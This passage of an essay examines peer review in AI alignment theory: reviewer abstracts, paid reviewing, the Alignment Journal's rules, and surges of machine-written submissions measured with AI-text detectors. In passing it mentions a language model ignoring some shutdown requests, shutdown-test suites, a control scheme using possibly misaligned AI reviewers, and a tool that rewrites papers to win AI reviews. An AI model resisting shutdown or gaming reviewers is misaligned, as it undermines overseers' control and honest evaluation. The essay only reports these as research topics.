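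Little is known yet about the effect of paying reviewers. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to follow up after the conference. The organizers thought this might be a reason to pay for the whole conversation, not only the first report. They also acknowledged that the conference deadline could explain the promptness. There was no group of unpaid reviewers to compare with. As of April 2026, almost eight months after the conference, the organizers had not sent the payments or asked reviewers how they felt about them.

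### What a reviewer abstract adds

Most journals reduce several hours of expert reading to an accept or reject decision. Some venues publish the full reviews, but readers must then follow a long argument in which people may not settle early objections until much later. A reviewer abstract is a compromise in which the discussion stays private and one reviewer writes the abstract that a reader would most want to see before reading the paper.

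Under the ODYSSEY instructions, reviewers were to cover a paper's caveats, strengths, weaknesses, implications and relationship to earlier work, in a suggested 150 to 500 words. They were to avoid an overall verdict and had to say what was wrong with anything weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. The April plans reproduce three of the resulting texts beside the authors' own abstracts.

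John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's "Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture" is about neural networks with random weights, before any training. Each unit in such a network applies an "activation function" to a weighted sum of its inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson ask when a very wide network behaves like a random function, so that its output for one input tells you almost nothing about its output for another. They prove that this happens exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and

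E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z is a random number from the standard bell curve.

One common activation function, ReLU, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is about 0.4, so it fails the condition. If you feed two unrelated inputs into a wide network of ReLU units, the weighted sums in the next layer have a correlation of about 0.32, because both inputs produce the same positive average. Subtracting that average from every unit's output reduces the correlation to zero. The function also must be nonlinear, because a linear one would leave any correlation between the inputs unchanged.

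The abstract explains this result and proposes such networks as a test case for the no-coincidence conjecture, but it doesn't state the conjecture. The anonymous reviewer gives a loose version, which is that if one of these networks has the rare property that no input makes all its outputs negative, then something in its structure concisely explains why. A network with 20 outputs and an input of 30 yes-or-no values, for example, has about a billion possible inputs. If the signs of its outputs behave like coin tosses, about one input in a million will make all 20 negative. You would therefore expect roughly a thousand such inputs, so a network with none is rare enough to need an explanation.

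The reviewer also calls the main theorem "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, and says which results it extends. The conjecture, too, builds on an earlier version, by Neyman and colleagues, about reversible Boolean circuits. The reviewer explains that people who study the insides of neural networks might care because, if the conjecture is true, any full explanation of a network ought to account for surprising properties like this one. A reader therefore learns in two paragraphs how much is new, which the abstract leaves unclear. The reviewer doesn't say how likely the conjecture is to be true.

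The other paper, Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", needs more help from its reviewer. It is about whether an agent that follows a decision theory would choose to keep following it. An agent that follows causal decision theory wouldn't if it expected to face Newcomb's problem next week. It would want to rewrite itself today, before the predictor examines it, into an agent that takes only box B. Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks a policy before making any observations, has no reason to rewrite itself.

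Demski's abstract is for readers who know the field. It lists the earlier work by name and describes communication between versions of an agent at different moments as a "release valve" for pressures that could lead to self-modification. Daniel Alexander Herrmann's reviewer abstract is more than four times as long and starts with the paper's definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Demski's abstract doesn't mention. Herrmann thinks this definition may be the paper's more significant contribution. Roughly, a problem is unfair if it penalizes a way of deciding for anything other than the resulting decisions.

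Decision theorists need such a definition, as Schwarz's example of Newcomb's Revenge showed. If people could agree on one, they could settle some disputes between theories without relying on intuitions about blackmail. Someone who compares decision theories but has no special interest in UDT might have skipped the paper after reading only Demski's abstract.

Herrmann then restates the two theorems in plain words. According to one, in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts its later self to follow its advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The other gives conditions under which that trust is self-fulfilling.

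Herrmann warns that the new theorems rely on strong assumptions, a criticism that Demski's abstract makes of earlier proofs. One is that different instances of an agent can recognize each other and coordinate. The formalism also treats two copies that see different colors in the same way as a single agent that might see either color. This suits updateless theories but not theories in which an agent revises its beliefs after an observation, so the framework can't easily be used to compare them neutrally. Demski acknowledges in the paper that the framework is tailored to UDT. Herrmann adds that readers who hope for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", since the paper mainly uses formalization to clarify concepts.

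The third example shows how a reviewer can respond when a paper's mathematics is more developed than its interpretation. Aryeh Brill's "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence" describes a predictor that divides limited capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which use more capacity but help with every task. General circuits appear abruptly once the capacity passes a threshold. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, points out that nothing in the model learns, because Brill calculates only the best way to divide the capacity. Saurous also finds that the paper has too much algebra relative to intuition and doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once. He says it is unclear which parameter values are realistic or how far anyone should believe the model. A hurried reader of Brill's abstract could mistake the abrupt change for a prediction about real AI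 systems.

The organizers chose these three examples to show the value of the format, so the others may be worse. They had also worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but reported very little conflict. That could mean the reviewers were fair, or that they softened their criticism. Under the journal's rules, authors who can't get a reviewer abstract changed may withdraw the paper, in which case neither is published. This gives an editor who wants to publish the paper a reason to look for gentler wording. Readers also can't see the reviews of rejected papers unless somebody makes them public.

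A reviewer abstract might have made the limits of the power-seeking theorems harder to miss. But some readers overlooked the caveats Turner and colleagues put in the paper, and they would presumably have overlooked a reviewer abstract too.

### The Alignment Journal's rules

The journal's founders wanted a permanent venue for papers that need closer review than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine learning conference. They chose a journal over a conference so they could publish year-round and draw reviewers from neighboring fields, not only from the people who submit. They also said workshops have poor quality filters and do little for an author's career.

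In early September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its staff and rules. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run its operations. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and usually recruit another editor to handle each paper. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Seven others, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, advise on strategy but don't normally handle papers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year, with some additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from the company NTT Research.

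A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." A theorem, a formal framework, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can meet this test. The watch-invariant definition would pass, since it applies to any system and has a counterexample. The formula A = C × O doesn't depend on a particular model either, but it isn't precise enough to be wrong. A finding that one language model ignores 4% of shutdown requests would fail unless the authors drew a more general conclusion from it.

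The editors then apply three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs and arguments must be sound, and the authors must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be novel in the strict sense, so the journal will take work that translates or combines existing ideas.
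- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

The value criterion is the hardest for a lightly formalized proposal to meet. "The oversight gap" is correct and might count as a small insight, but it is hard to name a researcher who should read it before anything else. To apply the criterion, reviewers must also predict how useful a paper will be, and one 2016 reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" apparently got this wrong.

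The editors want more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples, refutations of published work and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the authors can explain. "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, would fit the last description, since it proposes a formula and then shows exactly where it fails. This may be the most useful rule for conceptual work, because an author who expects that only successes will be published has a reason to hide the coin-toss example, and the next person to try the same formula would have to rediscover it.

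Editors turn down some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- interpretability findings about a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques without a principled basis, judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory
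- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

The rule about essays will probably cover many lightly formalized proposals, because an editor has to decide quickly whether a few definitions amount to a strong contribution. The rule about tests is also hard to apply. The editors say they especially welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but *ShutdownMod*, with its 63,000 tests, might count as such a study or as a test of what models tend to do that offers no theoretical advance.

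Unlike the proceedings, the journal is archival. Authors must also post a preprint. A workshop paper is eligible if its authors have since extended it substantially, for example with new theoretical results. Restoring proofs cut from the short version isn't enough.

### Open for submissions

The journal's editors first invited selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that submissions were open. They now call the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

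The Alignment Journal's home page listed no published papers that day, but it showed four under review, each with a button to volunteer as a reviewer.

| Paper | Subject | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" | When a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions | 0 of 2 |
| "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" | When a slightly wrong goal leads to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
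| "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity" | Whether capable agents must have a model of their surroundings | 1 of 2 |
| "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" | The limits of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

The first three build on theorems or formal models, and according to its abstract, the third extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see everything. "Fragility of Value" recommends designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, so Jessica Taylor's short workshop paper on them is still in use a decade later. The fourth surveys more than twenty methods. The editors sent it to review, which suggests that they don't apply the rule about surveys too strictly.

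The journal had filled three of nine reviewer places. Some of the papers may have been posted only days before, so this doesn't prove that the journal has trouble finding reviewers. But the survey, which probably demands the least specialized mathematics, has the most reviewers.

The organizers have published two useful figures on their venues' performance: the eight months that the first issue took and the $850 per paper at ODYSSEY. They haven't published turnaround times for the second issue. Nobody has measured whether paid reviewers find more errors than unpaid ones, whether recruited reviewers knew more about their papers than randomly assigned ones did, or whether readers choose papers better with a reviewer abstract than without one. The journal plans to adjust its payments according to how fast reviews arrive, how much editors agree on their quality and how satisfied authors are.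 These figures would help, but they don't measure whether anyone builds on the published papers.

The last missing measurement would be easy to make. The journal could show some readers only the author's abstract and others both abstracts, then ask them to name the paper's main limitation. Readers who saw only Demski's abstract for "Communication & Trust" would probably not mention that the framework is tailored to UDT.

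### Does payment distort reviewing?

Under the April plans, the journal would pay much more than ODYSSEY, most likely $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper. One possible scale starts with $100 plus $20 a page and doubles that amount for an excellent review. It adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, sent a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, sent two weeks early by the person who also writes the abstract, would earn $1,500. The organizers compared these payments with the cost of producing a typical American research paper, which they estimate at $50,000 to $200,000.

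The people who proposed paying reviewers listed most of the objections themselves. Payment can displace the wish to help. When Israeli day-care centers began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Reviewers may quarrel with an editor who rates their work as merely useful, or suspect that favorable reviews pay better. Editors may be generous to friends. Academics elsewhere may see the scheme as one more way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people can't accept payment at all, including many government employees and foreign students in the United States.

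The organizers replied that the payments are an experiment and that they will change or abandon it if it goes wrong. They added that reviewers can direct their payment to a nonprofit. This reply is reasonable as long as the organizers collect the data needed to tell whether the experiment has gone wrong.

Paying by the page would tend to underpay reviewers of short conceptual papers. The organizers argue that reviewing work grows roughly in line with length. That seems right for proofs, but much of the work in reviewing a lightly formalized proposal is finding out who had the idea first, which can take as long for four pages as for twenty. On the proposed scale, an ordinary review of a four-page paper would earn $180 before any bonus, compared with $500 for a 20-page paper. The plans also mention difficulty as another possible basis for payment, which would help.

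Evidence from other fields is only beginning to appear. According to the Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, *Biology Open* is testing payments of £220 per manuscript to reviewers who deliver a high-quality review within a set time. Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, interviewed the journal's editor in chief, Daniel Gorelick, who has released a preprint presenting the pilot as evidence that the approach is feasible. That is encouraging, but feasibility does not establish that payment improves reviews.

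A newer objection is that paid human experts may write worse reviews than AI does. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, including some that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. If that holds for alignment theory, the $3,000 spent per paper buys worse reviews than AI could provide.

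The Alignment Journal's plans for using AI cite a trial at the AAAI conference in which people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, the main things a reviewer of a conceptual paper has to assess. That trial used older models, so the weakness may be smaller now. The journal lets reviewers use AI freely if they disclose it and take responsibility for what they write. It may also buy a specialized AI report for each paper and show it to reviewers only after they submit their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

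### Speculative philosophy

When the founders announced the Alignment Journal, a reader asked whether they would accept very speculative philosophy, meaning work that isn't clear even to its author but tries to make progress on what matters most. The reader argued that the central questions about aligning advanced AI are philosophical and still lack basic concepts, so a journal that accepts only precise arguments might publish precise answers to the wrong questions.

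The founders called this a big question. They said they could review a field well only with a good editor in it, and that looking even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a technical subject. They thought separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical work might help but would be hard to get right. They also agreed that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for examples of papers it should publish. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and conceded that some of the more speculative writing probably couldn't appear in a journal.

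The September rules welcome moral philosophy, including metaethics, as well as decision theory and agent foundations. But they require an argument to be precise enough to be wrong, which rules out most of what the reader described. This seems right for a journal, because reviewers can do little to help an author who doesn't yet know what they are claiming. Such work can still go on the Alignment Forum, where readers can ask the author what they mean and get an answer the same day.

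### Insiders judging insiders

Alignment theory is a small field, and the people who run the journal wrote a good deal of it. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors introduced the off-switch game. Another senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, coauthored *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and a third, Vanessa Kosoy, used to work with MIRI. Aaronson, an adviser, is an author of one of the three ODYSSEY papers that the April plans use to advertise reviewer abstracts. None of this is improper, but such a group could easily come to share assumptions that an outsider would question. Reviewers will also know whose paper they are reading, because the founders think preprints and AI tools have made it futile to hide authors' names.

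The organizers' main reply is that they intend to bring in outsiders. Editors will normally invite at most one of the reviewers an author suggests. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, but an editor checks their expertise first. The journal is also developing AI tools to find qualified people whom the editors don't know and who may have few links to the field through citations or colleagues. In April it called the early results promising. The journal will name the reviewers of accepted papers by default, so a friendly reviewer risks their reputation. An adviser can serve as an ombudsman for complaints against editors.

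These measures should help, but volunteers may not bring in outside criticism, because someone who offers to review a dense paper on updateless decision theory probably already likes the subject. The founders accept that volunteers will differ from an ordinary pool of reviewers, but argue that the bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers.

The reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence" suggest that a journal needs reviewers from both inside and outside the field, since an outside specialist found the gaps in the proof and a safety adviser questioned the main assumption. In April the journal had not yet decided how many reviewers a paper should have, how to balance their backgrounds, or how to handle conflicts of interest.

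## Machine-written submissions at workshops and position paper tracks (2025 and 2026)

The reviewer who found the gaps in the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had to read it closely, which takes hours that few volunteers have. Since 2025 reviewers have had much more to read. A language model can write a fluent four-page paper in minutes, with definitions, a small theorem and references. Writing one used to take a person days, and that effort worked as a crude filter, because people seldom work for a week on a paper about an idea they don't take seriously.

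Complaints about "AI slop" tend to confuse who wrote a paper with whether its idea is sound and whether reviewers still have time to check. Someone might spend several months working out the oversight gap and then have a model write the paper, and people can write nonsense without any help. Reviewers can be worse off even when some of the machine-written papers are good.

Suppose a workshop gets 100 submissions, 20 of which deserve further work, and three reviewers each spend two hours on every paper. Reviewing takes 600 hours, or 30 for each good paper. If the workshop also gets 300 machine-written papers, ten of which deserve further work, it has 30 good papers instead of 20, but reviewing takes 2,400 hours, or 80 for each good paper. The machine-written papers account for 1,800 of those hours, or 180 for each of the ten good ones.

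### A generated paper that passed review

In an early test, the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organizers' agreement. The papers came from The AI Scientist-v2, a system the company had built to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. Reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones.

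One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33 out of 10, which would probably have been enough for acceptance. It tested a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the penalty didn't help. Sakana withdrew the paper after the reviews, as it had arranged with the organizers beforehand, because researchers hadn't yet agreed whether to publish machine-written papers alongside human ones. The company also found some mistakes, though they weren't the reason for the withdrawal. For example, the system credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Ian Goodfellow, when Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had introduced it in 1997.

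This was a modest success. Sakana's staff chose which papers to submit, the other two fell short of acceptance, and the company thought none of them good enough for the main conference. But the system had to run experiments for its paper. A lightly formalized proposal needs only prose and formulas, so it should be easier to generate, and its faults should be harder to expose.

### 801 submissions to one workshop

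By 2026 machine-written papers were reaching workshops without any such arrangement. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, although the 2026 edition came only seven months after the previous one. Its program chairs, who are experts in the subject, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts and often couldn't work out what an abstract claimed even after reading it three times.

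To measure the problem, the chairs then ran every paper and review from the three editions through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. They divided each text into chunks and flagged a chunk if Pangram's estimated probability of AI writing was above 0.75. A paper's score was the percentage of its chunks that were flagged. Pangram analyzes only the wording, so it can't detect whether a model also came up with the idea, wrote the code or ran the experiments.

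AI scores rose over the three editions, and so did the share of papers with a single author, from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The number of these papers grew from about 13 to nearly 200, which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's total growth. The share of papers whose first author had submitted another paper as first author rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of paper had higher AI scores than average. This fits the idea that AI tools now let people work without coauthors, who might have told them that a paper wasn't ready.

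Some of the growth has causes other than AI. Interpretability was expanding anyway, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop considered papers under review at NeurIPS, so anyone with a finished manuscript had little to lose by submitting it. The chairs didn't try to separate these causes.

Papers heavily flagged as machine-written had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. More than 90% of spotlight papers had AI-detection scores under 25%. Scores were higher in each lower tier and highest among rejected papers.

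For the papers rejected before review, this result is partly circular. The chairs used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and a second program to flag invented references. A chair then read each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected 59 of the 801 for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications. The circularity doesn't affect the papers that went to reviewers, who may have marked papers down for weak ideas or for sounding like a chatbot. Nobody can tell from acceptance rates how often a good idea was marked down for its prose.

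The chairs asked for permission to reproduce high-scoring abstracts as examples of machine writing, and nearly all the authors refused. The refusals don't suggest much pride in the work, though few people would enjoy having their writing used this way, even if they stood by every word.

### When a model also writes the review

Reviewers had also started using AI. Pangram classified almost every review from 2024 as human. In 2026 it flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and every chunk in 17%. Reviews are short, often only a chunk or two for each question on the form, so these figures are rougher than the ones for papers. The company behind Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR, but it sells the detector and benefits from alarming numbers.

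Heavily flagged papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 in reviews that read as AI-written and 3.08 in reviews that read as human. The chairs also found 24 such papers with at least one review of each kind, and on these the AI-sounding reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

The comparison is between reviews of the same paper, so the gap can't be explained by AI-written reviews going to better papers. With only 24 papers, the size of the gap is uncertain, and some of it may reflect a general leniency toward all papers. It could also arise because reviewers who have a model write their reviews may not care much about the outcome. Whatever the cause, a workshop could accept a paper that nobody, including its author, has understood. A program like the one Yang, Sha and colleagues built, which rewrites papers to get better reviews from AI reviewers, would make this more likely.

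The NeurIPS guidance for workshops works out to one reviewer per paper, so the 742 papers left after the early rejections would have needed 742 reviewers. Interpretability may have that many people who can judge a routine experiment, but agent foundations probably has fewer qualified reviewers than that.

The workshop also had room for only about 200 posters. More papers than that met the chairs' standard, so they accepted the rest as virtual posters instead of rejecting them. If submissions double twice more, the workshop will receive about 3,200, roughly what ICLR received in 2022.

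### NeurIPS opens a track for arguments

The NeurIPS position paper track, which began in 2025, takes papers that argue for a view. That makes it closer to conceptual alignment work than interpretability research is, since most interpretability papers report experiments.

The NeurIPS position paper track had a difficult first year in 2025, even though AI writing was not yet the main concern. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports 657 submissions and 140 desk rejections, which are papers the chairs rejected before any reviewer read them. People did all of the screening and read each paper twice before rejecting it. They rejected papers whose argument they couldn't follow or whose title didn't match the argument.

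They also turned away papers they called "semi-technical", which presented a technical method, backed it with benchmarks, and argued that everyone should adopt it. Engelhardt and Gorman thought that technical reviewers should judge such papers and suggested workshops as an alternative. "The oversight gap" has no benchmarks, but it ends by recommending its own formula to AI companies, so it might have met the same objection.

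The track accepted 40 (about 8%) of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals and desk rejections. It was short of reviewers in this first year, before it received many machine-written papers. NeurIPS (2025) acknowledged that more reviewers than expected had failed to finish or stopped answering. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers to get three reviews for each paper, and they missed their deadlines. They warned authors to prepare to submit elsewhere before the decisions came out.

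For 2026, a new group of chairs, including Seth Lazar, also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, required authors to write their papers themselves. Authors could use AI in their research, but they could use it on the final text only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They also had to declare how they had used it. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. The main conference had a different policy.

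The chairs then checked the submissions with Pangram, and NeurIPS (2026) published the results. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) got the top score of 100%. By default, Pangram divides a text into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags those it classifies as probably containing AI-generated text. A score of 100% means that it flagged every window, but the author could still have written some of the sentences in each.

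The chairs compared the track with others at NeurIPS and with FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability whose papers have a similar style. The table gives the share of papers at or above each score. (The chairs' own count of the 2026 position papers varies between 969 and 971.)

| Venue | Score of 100% | 90% or more | 50% or more | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
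| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |
| FAccT, 2022 | None | None | None | 159 |

AI writing increased sharply in both NeurIPS tracks, but in 2026 a top score was about 13 times as common among position papers as among dataset papers. One likely reason is that a dataset paper has to describe something the authors built, while a model can produce an entire position paper from a one-sentence thesis. If so, lightly formalized proposals are probably vulnerable too. The FAccT samples are weaker evidence because they contain only accepted papers, and reviewers may have rejected the machine-written ones.

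### How the chairs set the threshold

A 300-word window is too coarse to enforce a rule that allows copy-editing, so the chairs tried smaller ones. To see how much machine-written text these would miss, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, the average was 91% and seven of the ten scored at least 90%, but none reached 100%. With 50-word windows, none reached 90%. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, which cut the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

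They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the uses that the policy permitted, such as proofreading, and flagged those that the policy clearly forbade, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged the passage if the model wrote 20% or less of it.

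| Score | Further evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or another desk rejection | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without the usual right of appeal and put another 123 (12.7%) at risk. The published figures are hard to reconcile. If 12.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, that is also about 123 papers, but the first row has only 77. Some of the others may be in the second or third row.

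Researchers who submitted the other 123 papers had until 15 June to show how they had written them. They needed a version history with a draft from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits hadn't added any substantive content and that a person had checked them. This is a much better way to test whose ideas a paper contains than using the detector, but an honest author who had kept only the final file would fail.

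### The dispute over errors

According to the chairs, audits had put Pangram's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, or about one wrongly flagged paper in 969. Their own check was consistent with that rate but less precise. Pangram scored all 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, below 50%. With no false alarms in 159 papers, the actual rate could still be almost 2%, or about 18 papers in 969, though the stricter thresholds should have reduced that number.

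The false-positive rate is less certain for authors who used AI in a permitted way. The chairs tested each permitted use on only ten passages. None were flagged, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. A paper needed far more than one flagged window to be penalized, but an author who had a model polish the whole text would run the same risk in every window.

One rejected researcher publicly objected that the detector was uncalibrated and that the conference shouldn't base rejections on it. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, but didn't conclude that AI had written those papers.

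These scores are embarrassing for the chairs, but they don't show the rejections were wrong. All are below 80%, so none would have led to rejection unless the author had denied using AI or declared nothing. Larger windows also give higher scores, so a fair comparison should use the 100-word windows. The chairs may also have used AI on papers for venues that allowed it. If they wrote those papers without it, a score of 69% is a serious error. They could clear this up by saying how they wrote the papers.

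Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether a paper's argument was sound. The chairs accepted that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who don't, but held that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling them apart. They argued that fluent AI text can stray from what its authors meant, and that reviewers are left to check it. Their rule is therefore best understood as a way to ration reviewers' time, and some of the 178 papers may have been sound.

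### arXiv and LessWrong restrict what people can post

Authors whose papers are rejected by a conference can usually still post them online, which for most machine learning researchers means on arXiv, a website for papers that haven't necessarily been peer reviewed. In *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. It added that workshop review generally isn't rigorous enough to count.

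404 Media reported that arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of old rules. arXiv had never officially accepted such papers by default, but moderators had let in good ones when few were submitted. By 2025 it was getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". This is good evidence of a problem with review articles, but the case against position papers rested more on the general point that language models make it easy to write any paper without new results.

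If a moderator classifies "The oversight gap" as a position paper, acceptance at a workshop won't get it onto arXiv, although such papers usually go to workshops. If the moderator decides that its theorem makes it a research article, arXiv's rule doesn't apply. This gives authors a new reason to add a theorem, even when the argument doesn't need one. One critic of the rule argued that workshops often review papers better than overloaded conferences do, because experts in the niche run them.

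SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, went further. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away papers on AI models, including theories about the future of AI, for about three months from November 2025. It wanted to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy.

From January 2026, arXiv required new authors to have an endorsement from an established one, and an academic email address was no longer enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submitted unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's instructions left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. It also catches only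 careless authors, because a machine-written framework with real references and an empty formula would pass.

arXiv's broadest limit took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person can now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time, and that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

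Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. The cap may have worked as intended, since it targets the few people who submit a great deal, and the total could have risen faster without it. It won't affect someone who writes two or three theory papers a year.

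LessWrong also received many machine-written submissions, but it has no reviewers. In March 2025, its moderators published a policy that allows AI assistance if the author adds significant value, understands and vouches for everything in the post, and avoids typical chatbot style. Their rough guideline is that authors spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. The notice that moderators sent to rejected newcomers in 2025 singled out posts that introduce a new concept and terminology to explain how language models work, often in terms of recursion, emergence or consciousness.

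That comes close to describing a lightly formalized proposal. "Corrigibility" also introduced a concept and a term for it. Moderators who see many such posts from strangers have good reason to assume the next one is worthless, and they will usually be right. But the rule makes it harder for an unknown author with a worthwhile idea to be read, and LessWrong used to be one of the best places for such authors to go.

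### The case for allowing AI writing

Despite having to read the 801 submissions, the chairs of the interpretability workshop think researchers should embrace AI. It can find errors in code and proofs, search the literature and help people whose first language isn't English. A literature search is especially useful for conceptual papers. A model could have found that auditors already check the largest items first, and "The oversight gap" could then have addressed this before review.

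The chairs also think that research done entirely by AI may be worth reading. They mention an OpenAI model's counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of Paul Erdős, which mathematicians verified and praised, and Terence Tao's remark that he enjoys reading some AI-generated proofs. A rule against machine-written text would be foolish if it kept out results like these. But mathematicians could check the counterexample and already knew that the conjecture mattered. Judging whether a new framework's definitions describe anything important is still slow work for a reviewer.

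Avasthi (2026) objects to rationing itself. People who work with AI can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. In Avasthi's view, the amount of science that enters the record should depend on how much science people do, but arXiv's cap makes it depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. In a note, Avasthi discloses that Claude organized the post from a rant, and that Avasthi then argued with Claude and revised the draft.

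This is a good argument against treating a count of papers as a measure of quality. It works less well for workshops, where the limit is reviewers' time. If a lab produces ten sound papers in a month, somebody still has to read them, and reading hasn't sped up as much as writing. AI reviewers could close the gap, and the Alignment Journal already lets its reviewers use AI if they disclose it. But the scores at the interpretability workshop are a reason for some caution about relying on AI reviewers to reject machine-written papers.

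Some proposals would let authors use AI freely but make them bear more of the consequences. The workshop's chairs suggest publishing all authors' names after double-blind review, even for rejected papers, as ICLR already does. People might then think harder about what they submit. One reader of their analysis doubted this would help, because most authors behind the current surge in submissions don't care about their reputation. Another reader suggested separate venues for AI-assisted safety research, which would spare other reviewers but need reviewers of their own.

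*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal where single-author papers had increased 13-fold in a year, chose a quota. Each researcher has an annual budget, and every submission uses part of each author's budget. A single-author paper uses half, and a paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each person's budget. A researcher can therefore submit at most two papers alone in a year, or one alone and four with nine authors each. The journal doesn't have to work out who wrote the text, and coauthors have a reason to read a paper before using part of their budget on it. The quota is hard on a theorist who works alone and has three good ideas in a year, but regular reviewers for the journal get twice the budget.

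## How many short theory papers are followed up

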